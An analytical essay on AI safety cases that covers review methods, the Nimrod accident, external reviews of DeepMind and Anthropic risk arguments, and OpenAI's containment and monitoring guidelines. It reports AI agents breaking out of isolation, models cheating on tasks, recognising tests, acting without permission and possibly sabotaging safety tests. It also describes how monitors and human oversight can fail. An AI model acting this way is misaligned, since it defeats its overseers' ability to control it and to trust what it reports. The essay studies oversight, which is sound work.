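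A more recent example is in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people, and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. Its safety case claims that staff would suspend the agent if they confirmed that it was scheming. The paper considers three doubts about timing:

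| Doubt | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmful code could reach a robot before anyone suspends the agent | No code enters the product until it has passed review, and staff withdraw the agent's earlier code if they detect a problem later |
| The agent could become more capable during the three months the case covers | After any update, the agent can propose code but not add it until staff have repeated the checks |
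| Suspending the agent does nothing about code in robots already sold | Staff audit those robots and recall them if necessary, while physical limits on the robots reduce the harm, and the rest becomes residual risk |

The responses to the first two doubts are good if the controls work, which RobotCorp has yet to show. It plans to trigger a real alarm, run the whole shutdown and record how long it takes. That would be better evidence than a rehearsed test, though managers might still behave differently if large orders were at stake.

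### Assurance 2.0

Both examples follow Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. The developer builds a positive case for the claim, searches for defeaters, and then assesses the remaining doubts. The aim is to be confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". This standard is weaker than proof because it allows doubts that would not change the decision. It also depends on which doubts people find credible. Before July 2026, OpenAI's staff might not have taken seriously the idea that agents would use a package manager as a message board.

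In the positive case, every step above the evidence should be deductive, so if the narrower claims and the warrant are true, the claim above them must be true. The uncertainty is then in the evidence and the warrants, where a reviewer can find it. Once experts judge the evidence for a claim strong enough, they treat the claim as true for the rest of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how strong the evidence must be, presumably because that depends on how dangerous the system is.

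The method favours varied evidence. If E₁ is the evidence the developer already has and E₂ is a new item, the confidence in claim C grows by this factor:

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

The factor is large when E₂ is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given E₁ alone. In the earlier float-switch example, the engineer was about two-thirds sure that the switch worked after it passed one button test. A second pass in the button test multiplies her confidence by only about 1.01, because she already expected it. A pass in the liquid test instead multiplies her confidence by about 1.5 and leaves her 99% sure.

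Warrants can also refer to reusable theories, which are bodies of knowledge with their own methods and documents. In another branch of the expanded cyber case, the inference is that because no past novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, one that uses AI won't either. A theory of how such losses grow would have to support that inference. An industry committee could examine the theory once, and each developer would then only have to show that it suited their system and that they had applied it correctly. But a mistake in a shared theory would affect every case that used it. Here the obvious mistake would be to assume that attacks using AI spread no faster than earlier ones.

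Assurance 2.0 relies on people whose job is to find fault with the argument. The writers of a safety case want it to succeed, which can bias their choice of tests without their noticing. Barrett and colleagues propose that the writers first challenge their own argument, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Staff from elsewhere in the company would then challenge it, followed by outsiders. The paper compares this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. In a safety case, the biases will cancel out only if the challengers have enough time and information, and a colleague with two days to read the case has little time or information.

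### Recording each doubt

A developer may dismiss a doubt for a good reason, but a year later nobody on the staff may remember the reason. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers record such doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently and often leave out the reasoning. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record from 46 papers and their own experience. These include who raised the doubt and how, why it matters, the assumptions behind it, the system version it concerns and the risk that remains after the response.

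The result is a one-page card for each defeater. It begins with an identifier, a type, a date and a status (such as open, mitigated or residual), followed by six questions. The last column of the table shows an invented card for the shutdown test.

| Question | What the card records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, and the source of the doubt | The test may not resemble a real emergency, according to an outside reviewer |
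| Why? | The reasons, assumptions and severity | Managers lose nothing in a drill, and one day's delay breaks the seven-day claim |
| Who? | The expertise of the people or tools involved | Two security engineers, but nobody who handles sales |
| When? | The trigger, frequency and stage of the system's life | Whenever a shutdown would interrupt paying customers |
| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions | The emergency protocol for the public product |
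| How? | The response, its reliability, its limits and the residual risk | An independent officer can order a shutdown, but may be hard to reach at night |

This card shows that nobody who understood the commercial pressure had examined the doubt. In one of Gohar and colleagues' own examples, a drone combines several sensors to detect other aircraft, and its safety case assumes that the extra sensors make it more reliable. The card notes that badly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce each other's mistakes. It also records that the proposed remedy isn't available for every drone, so some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

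Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how engineers use the cards in practice. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many trivial doubts to make the case look well tested but omits the serious ones. A regulator who counted resolved cards would encourage this. She would learn more by checking whether a few of the dismissed doubts were dismissed for good reasons.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

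A complete set of records is of limited use to a manager who can't follow it. Barrett and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case is becoming less reliable as evidence that its writers understood the system. Developers are in a hurry, and AI can now produce documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

The paper proposes that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case whose main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. They must show that they understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the reasons for considering that decision rather than another. They should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it.

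Two exercises can test these abilities. In one, an expert plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it. In the other, the expert changes a fact, such as how reliable the oversight is, and the decision-maker writes down how the change will affect the argument before seeing the answer.

The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand, which serves the same purpose as the safety case's list of residual doubts. For each gap, they record whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive may not know how a test works, which is acceptable if only the result matters and she has good grounds to trust the people who ran it. If the decision depends on an assumption she only half understands, she has to learn more, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or refuse to decide.

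Four people tried the method on RobotCorp over twelve weeks, with support from a team leader and Bloomfield, who devised the method. They looked for simplifications that were false but close enough to the truth to be useful. They took four candidates from Google DeepMind's scheming case. None qualified, and three became defeaters, including the assumption that stealth in people is a good guide to stealth in AI. The team also changed the question from whether to deploy the coding agent to whether to keep paying for the controls that deployment would need. These results suggest that the method helps people find doubts. It is still unknown whether the method can measure a manager's understanding, because the team designed the tests but never gave them to anyone.

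### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose a main claim depends on ten sub-claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This is the product method. If the sub-claims are not independent, the developer can add up the doubts instead. Ten doubts of 5% come to 50%, so the confidence in the main claim is at least 50%:

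P(all true) ≥ 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

The true figure equals this lower bound only if no two sub-claims are ever false together, and it is 95% if they are always false together. The inequality behind this sum-of-doubts method holds without independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that this method also assumes it.

Their paper applies both methods to the seven-day claim, with these invented figures:

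| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within a day | 60% | 80% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer shuts the model down within a day | 80% | 70% |
| The steps follow without delay | – | 80% |

Multiplying all seven figures gives about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the other method gives a floor of zero. To reach 95% confidence by either method, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of every item, and these seven items are a small part of one safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that sure of, for example, how executives will behave in an emergency.

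Both methods also give more thorough arguments lower scores. Leaving out the four warrants would raise the product from 17% to 43%, although the system would be no safer and the argument would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby allow engineers to correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but then the number depends on the engineers' judgement again.

Other methods can represent more complicated arguments. In a Bayesian network, the developer states how each claim depends on others. For example, claims about detection and shutdown may be linked because the same tired team would handle both. Dempster-Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance, so an expert can put 60% on a claim, 10% on its negation and leave 30% uncommitted. Both methods can represent separate arguments for the same claim, such as the stealth and situational awareness arguments in Google DeepMind's scheming case.

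More sophisticated methods still need numbers to start from, and those are mostly guesses. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of a human forecasting site. The panel then gave a 67% probability, give or take 6 points, that the doubt in the template about developers' incentives not to shut a system down is justified. That margin measures only how much the answer varied between runs, and copies of one model could agree closely and all be wrong.

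In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for quantifying confidence. According to Barrett and colleagues, the pair found that the methods could give implausible results, and that supporters usually illustrated the methods with examples instead of testing them. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service. Of the 19 practitioners Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

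Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to escape this criticism because they use numbers only after judging the argument sound, and because their calculations are cautious. Caution does make false reassurance less likely, but a lower bound of zero is useless to someone who has to make a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them to compare arguments and to find where more work would help most.

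In the example of the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting a doubt about the monitoring would raise confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85%, and the overall result from 17% to 25%. Refuting the doubt about the shutdown would raise confidence in that evidence from 80% to 90%, but the overall result only to 20%. The developer should therefore probably look at the monitoring first.

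That conclusion holds under a different assumption. The doubt about the shutdown concerns the warrant, so it would make more sense to raise the 70% in the last column. Raising that figure to 90% would bring the overall result to 22%, and even raising it to 100% would bring the result only to 25%, the same as for the monitoring. Nobody should release a model because of these percentages, but a safety team with a month to work could reasonably use them to decide where to start.

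## Independent review and the record of weak safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot pipe. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

In his 2009 report on the loss, Haddon-Cave found that the people who worked on this safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk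 and prevented the loss.

The safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe, which was the conclusion it was supposed to test. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but mostly about faults that happen often. A fire like this one requires several unlikely events to coincide, and engineers had added the refuelling equipment long after the aircraft first flew.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

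Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble starts with the task, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and read doubtful evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. An engineer who wants to show that the solvent tank can't overflow may be satisfied with sixty passes of the button test. If her job were to make the tank overflow, she would probably ask within minutes what the test doesn't cover.

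Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe while they can still change the design. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with the losses to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people. For each command, the engineers ask whether harm could follow if it doesn't come, comes at the wrong moment or when it isn't needed, or lasts too long or too short a time. For the tank, the most important command is the one that stops the pump. A stuck float, a broken wire, or a lorry driver who is behind schedule and holds down the override could prevent it. An engineer who only went through the list of parts could easily miss the driver.

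Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind GSN, complained about "safety case shelf-ware" in 2008, before the Nimrod report. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a document that only rubber-stamps a decision. In their view, a proper safety case reports the results of a search for hazards but can't replace that search. Leveson's method could supply it. Other defenders, including Bloomfield, want the safety case itself to include a deliberate search for defeaters.

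Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but rename it a "risk case", so that its writers would think about danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it.

The defenders are right that the format of a safety case allows a serious search for danger. But Leveson's objection is mainly about motive. The defenders' replies depend on writers who want to find faults in their own work, or on outsiders who will find those faults for them, though the Nimrod safety case did have an outside reviewer.

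The accident record can't settle whether safety cases improve safety. Buhl and colleagues found little hard evidence either way, which is unsurprising because major disasters are rare. An industry that averages one every ten years would need thirty years without one before anybody could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Governments also tend to change several things at once. After Piper Alpha, Britain required safety cases, but it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, so any of these changes could explain a fall in accidents. The Nimrod crash proves that an aircraft with a safety case can still be dangerous, but one crash can't show whether safety cases help on average.

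### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In April 2026, six reviewers published a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

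The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve Gemini or had published it as research. Gemini's model card cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a decision to deploy. That seems a little harsh if it was only research, but it is the right test for anyone who wants to rely on the case.

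The six reviewers then found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In an earlier paper, the company had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. This gave reviewers no specific threshold to check against, so the six defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

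The definition of the system was also unclear. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a model in use, with eleven components, and pointed out that DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. The gap matters for both abilities that DeepMind claimed the model lacked. A model that is bad at working out where it is running may read this in its instructions or piece it together from notes kept over many sessions. It may also need less stealth if it can chain together steps that each look too harmless to set off an alarm.

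The safety case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. It was supposed to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but DeepMind gave no measurable condition that would end it sooner. The reviewers noted that DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities the case assumed were missing, because planning and awareness of its surroundings make a model more useful.

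Their strongest criticism concerns the claim that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's support for this was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
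- On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

At both Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, one bad change got through the ordinary checks in a system with wide reach, and nobody had to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe under the reviewers' own definition, so CrowdStrike is the more important example. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, whereas its argument was about a model acting on purpose. That reply would be weak, because a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and let everyone take it for a mistake.

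If stealth isn't necessary, the safety case depends only on the tests of situational awareness. If each set of tests had a 10% chance of being wrong, as in the earlier example, the chance that the whole argument was wrong would rise from 1% to 10%. The reviewers also doubted the awareness step. The papers that DeepMind cited showed that awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum a model needs to do severe harm.

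The reviewers also described ways today's model could weaken the safeguards on a later one. Suppose Gemini helps to write the software that DeepMind uses for safety tests, and slightly loosens a pass mark. Months later, a more capable model passes a test that it should have failed. The reviewers rated deliberate sabotage of this kind as having low to moderate but rising plausibility. They were more worried about a version that needs no bad intent, in which staff check the model's work less and less because it is usually good, until nobody understands the code well enough to notice a problem. They considered this highly plausible unless oversight is strong.

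They used this material to build three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. The first is that tests of behaviour in a few tasks can't establish that a dangerous ability is absent, especially without proof that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. The second is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it, and that human reviewers get tired, trust machines too much and can't keep up with the volume of a model's work. The third is that tests of a finished product are never enough for a system that could do severe harm. Aviation and nuclear companies also have to show that their organisation and development process are sound.

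The reviewers noticed that DeepMind's main claim covered all severe harm, while the text mostly discussed scheming. From DeepMind's explanation, they understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But an argument that depends on oversight is at least partly a control argument, and DeepMind had presented its argument as one about inability.

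DeepMind may have had a list of hazards, a target for reducing the risk or a description of its oversight, but it published none of them with the paper, so the reviewers spent much of their time building substitutes. Many of their final criticisms were already in their notes from the first reading, and they wrote that with closer contact they might have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing documents. They also praised the safety case for being clearer about its structure and weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a model, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

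To address these difficulties, they recommend that a developer state which decision the safety case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, and explain when the case stops being valid. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists and what part it plays, and let trusted reviewers see it. Reviewers should list the hazards and judge how dangerous the system is before they read the developer's answers. Another recommended step is to weigh the evidence with formal measures. The two people who did this found that the exercise helped their own thinking, but they did not find the results useful.

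Bloomfield, one of the six, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so their praise of it deserves some caution. Readers can check the criticisms themselves, for example by looking at whether DeepMind defined severe harm.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has had much better access to Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6.

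Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. In 2025 it mainly disputed how far Anthropic could rely on reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this left out simple thoughts, such as noticing a test and deciding to behave, which a model might not need to write down.

The disagreements were more serious for Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that the model very probably could not hide misaligned goals from its tests, but METR was "uncertain" about this. The model might recognise the artificial test scenarios, and it had already misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment missed. On its own tasks, METR had found cheating in 19 of Opus 4.6's runs and five of Opus 4.5's, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

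Access also let METR learn things that were not in the published report. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

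Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research was a disputed survey of 16 of its staff. It asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three people first said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. After contacting those five to clarify their answers, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do it.

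METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same reassuring result. The form also included a statement that it was a main input to a decision about the model's safety level, and a question about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. A survey like this can lean towards reassurance even if everyone involved is honest, which is Leveson's point.

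METR concluded that the evidence in this part of the report was not enough to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A company that quoted only METR's agreement would give the wrong impression of its safety case.

METR's use of the public record is somewhat like the reasoning about the Nimrod. I think it is more defensible in METR's case, because many people with strong reasons to automate their research had tried the model, and success would have been hard to miss. The same record would be much weaker evidence that a model doesn't sabotage something once in a million uses.

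Anthropic changed its reports in response to these reviews. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. In March 2026, Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. This is a good result, but readers of only the final version will not see how many problems the company's own staff had missed. For the section on automated research, METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommended the original, which covers the report as METR first received it.

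In 2025 METR also warned that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. These terms did not apply to the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who call their work "relatively lightweight".

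METR published a separate and much deeper assessment on 5 November, after spending about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" how much development was speeding up.

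Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

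McCandlish may well be right about the roadmap. As a result, the public has a better-informed reviewer than before but has to take more of its work on trust. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its reviews, which helps, but it depends on them for access. A company that dislikes one review can give METR less access for the next.

### Doubts about safety cases for AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises an objection much like Leveson's. He thinks writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would spend their time arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about the risk, particularly evidence of danger that would persuade other people. He also worries about tests that a company would cite if the results were good and ignore if they were bad.

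Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risk from the start of development is what a safety case is for. They think Greenblatt has rediscovered the old complaint about paper safety. They also dispute Bowen and colleagues' interpretation of the Ministry of Defence's standards as allowing a developer to stop testing once it has one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues are persuasive about what a safety case should contain, but Greenblatt is worried about how writing one affects the people who write it.

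Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper set out the four families of argument, says safety cases had the opposite effect on him. He expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Working through them, he noticed that a model could turn hostile too rarely for any test to catch, then repeat the argument that convinced it to its other copies. Trying to rule this out led him to think that developers will need a variety of models whose faults don't coincide.

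Both may be right about different people. A researcher who is free to conclude that the argument fails may learn a great deal from writing it, while an employee whose company has already announced the release date is in a worse position to do so.

Greenblatt also doubts that companies in a hurry will produce strong safety cases. If extremely capable AI arrives within about four years, he thinks they are unlikely to have good enough protection against either state hackers or scheming. He doesn't expect them to slow down voluntarily when they can't make a safety case. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a partial counterexample, though it came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, thinks the field spends too much effort on plans that only work if companies and governments are willing to make serious sacrifices.

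Clymer is more hopeful about misuse and has argued that leading developers could already give high assurance against it. The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 make this harder to believe. He expects high assurance for systems far more capable than people to be at least five years away. But he thinks a couple of years of careful research could make developers more than 90% confident in such a system. They would start with an AI they had good reason to trust, have it build and vouch for a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process. With ten steps, each would have to be about 99% reliable to reach 90% overall, and an early mistake could corrupt every later judgement.

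These are the opinions of a few individuals, who disagree more about psychology than about policy. Greenblatt and Clymer both prefer that, for now, companies publish risk reports that describe the dangers they find, without having to prove that a model is safe. Clymer adds that American politicians associate safety cases with documents hundreds of pages long and with slow European regulators.

A risk report is easier to ask for than a safety case, and a company can publish one even when the news is bad. But the name won't prevent confirmation bias, just as the name "risk case" would not have protected the Nimrod. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees appeared in a risk report, and its wording came to light only because an outside reviewer had access to the questionnaire.

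## Who decides on a safety case and when it must be revised

A safety case affects what a developer does only if someone who is free to refuse must approve it before the work goes ahead. METR could publish its disagreements with Anthropic but had no power to stop the company from releasing a model.

### Turning a document into a decision

At the paint factory, the site manager might own the safety case for the solvent tank, so he is responsible for its accuracy and revises it when the yard changes. The fire officer and the head of maintenance must both sign it before the first delivery, and either can refuse. An engineer who thinks the float switch needs a better test puts this in writing, and the manager must reply.

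A hose could still burst while a lorry is unloading. The manager records this residual risk, explains why he isn't reducing it further, and signs to accept it. The approvers also agree in advance what will stop deliveries, such as a failed switch test, so that nobody has to argue about it while a lorry is waiting.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about an early version, argues that advisers need a veto. It cites the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not prevent.

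Challenger also shows that a veto is useful only if the person who holds it will use it under pressure. The engineers' employer, Morton Thiokol, first recommended against the launch, but its managers changed their position after NASA objected.

The board committee is another safeguard. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee supposedly has an effective right to halt a model's release. But halting a release would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during internal testing.

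### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The guidelines of 28 September 2026 would let people refuse earlier, before a training team starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover later use of the model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, so the approvers may have to decide how far a document can fall short of one.

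The team's safety documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, the developer tries not to reward a model for cheating, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. Agents and staff look for flawed exercises, and the developer adjusts the graders to penalise cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets a level of recognition at which further progress stops. Automated graders must not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, because penalising suspicious reasoning could teach the model to leave it out and cheat anyway.

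To test containment, the developer uses saved versions of the models in training to attack its own isolation, after analysing whether this is safe. It also tests every service a model could access, which would include the package manager that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. It keeps transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them.

Monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches most real misbehaviour even if it also raises false alarms. Suppose agents misbehave in 20 of a million sessions, and a monitor flags 19 of those along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to find the 19 real cases among about 1,000 false alarms. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, but a tired engineer could still acknowledge one without investigating it.

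*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval process for a training run. A second person writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

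Separate vetoes protect against one manager's optimism, but not against pressure to meet a release date that all the managers care about. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management. A veto for technical staff seems more valuable than one for the board, since technical staff are likely to be the first to know when a test has gone wrong.

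The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. That gives them a reason to care about safety, but it could also discourage them from reporting incidents. The company would do better to judge leaders by how they handle incidents than by how many they have. Internal overseers, such as the board committee, can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

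If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, staff must be ready to pause every affected run at once. The developer should also be able to trace what a misaligned model has been used for, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The model may have written training data or graded other models before anyone noticed its misalignment, and stopping it would not undo that work.

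The guidelines also call for an account of residual risk and for stronger responses to more severe incidents. thezvi worries about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because a list can look complete and still omit the danger that matters. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up. He is right, because if only successful escapes counted, good containment would hide the evidence that a model had been trying to escape.

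After a serious incident, researchers look for its cause in the model's training. They can remove one part of the training at a time to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often it recurs. Employees can request the original transcripts and samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI would tell affected outside parties as soon as possible, and publish its findings and planned improvements after the investigation.

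thezvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today", but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. That seems a fair assessment. Most of the measures concern how carefully the developer works, not how dangerous the result may be. The approvers also need to know how much risk they may accept.

### What OpenAI said was in use by November

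OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

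OpenAI had another reason for these precautions besides the July break-in. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through misconfigured DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It is part of the system that runs the models, so individual research teams don't have to build their own. But someone first has to give the instruction, and in August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, about fifty times as long, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. An automatic stop avoids some of this delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that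 work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The November account is less definite than the September guidelines about who decides. Under the November wording, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas the September guidelines give named leaders a veto over training runs. The November wording would make it easier for a manager to avoid a difficult review.

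OpenAI has shown that it can refuse a release. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. This is better evidence of a working veto than the August pause, because the company acted on its own tests of the model rather than on an attack the model had carried out. But the refusal was relatively easy, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could keep selling it.

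Outsiders are starting to check some of the claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work with the company's internal models and systems. Apollo's part, which looks much like a branch of a safety case, will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert oversight, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

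Apollo can publish its conclusions, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from employees that can't be established independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

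### From the first design to retirement

A review before each stage is closer to what the York researchers want. They think a safety case should follow a system from its first design to its retirement instead of justifying its release after the fact. Feakins and colleagues, for example, criticise Clymer and colleagues for concentrating on a limited "deployment window" and only mentioning that their framework could be adapted to training.

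On the York view, the safety argument should influence decisions made long before testing. A developer might change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. Managers might also reject a new architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. If they wait until just before release to consider the safety argument, they will already have paid for training and will be reluctant to start again.

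Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Separate cases are convenient because different teams hold the evidence, but they can easily omit a problem that affects more than one stage. Suppose a model cheats during training, and staff stop it after it has written exercises for its successor. The successor's safety case may not mention the old model. Tracing a misaligned model's uses, as OpenAI proposes, would help here.

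A safety case also has to cover a model's retirement. If a developer stops selling a model but keeps the weights, a thief can still copy them, so somebody has to delete the weights or remain responsible for guarding them.

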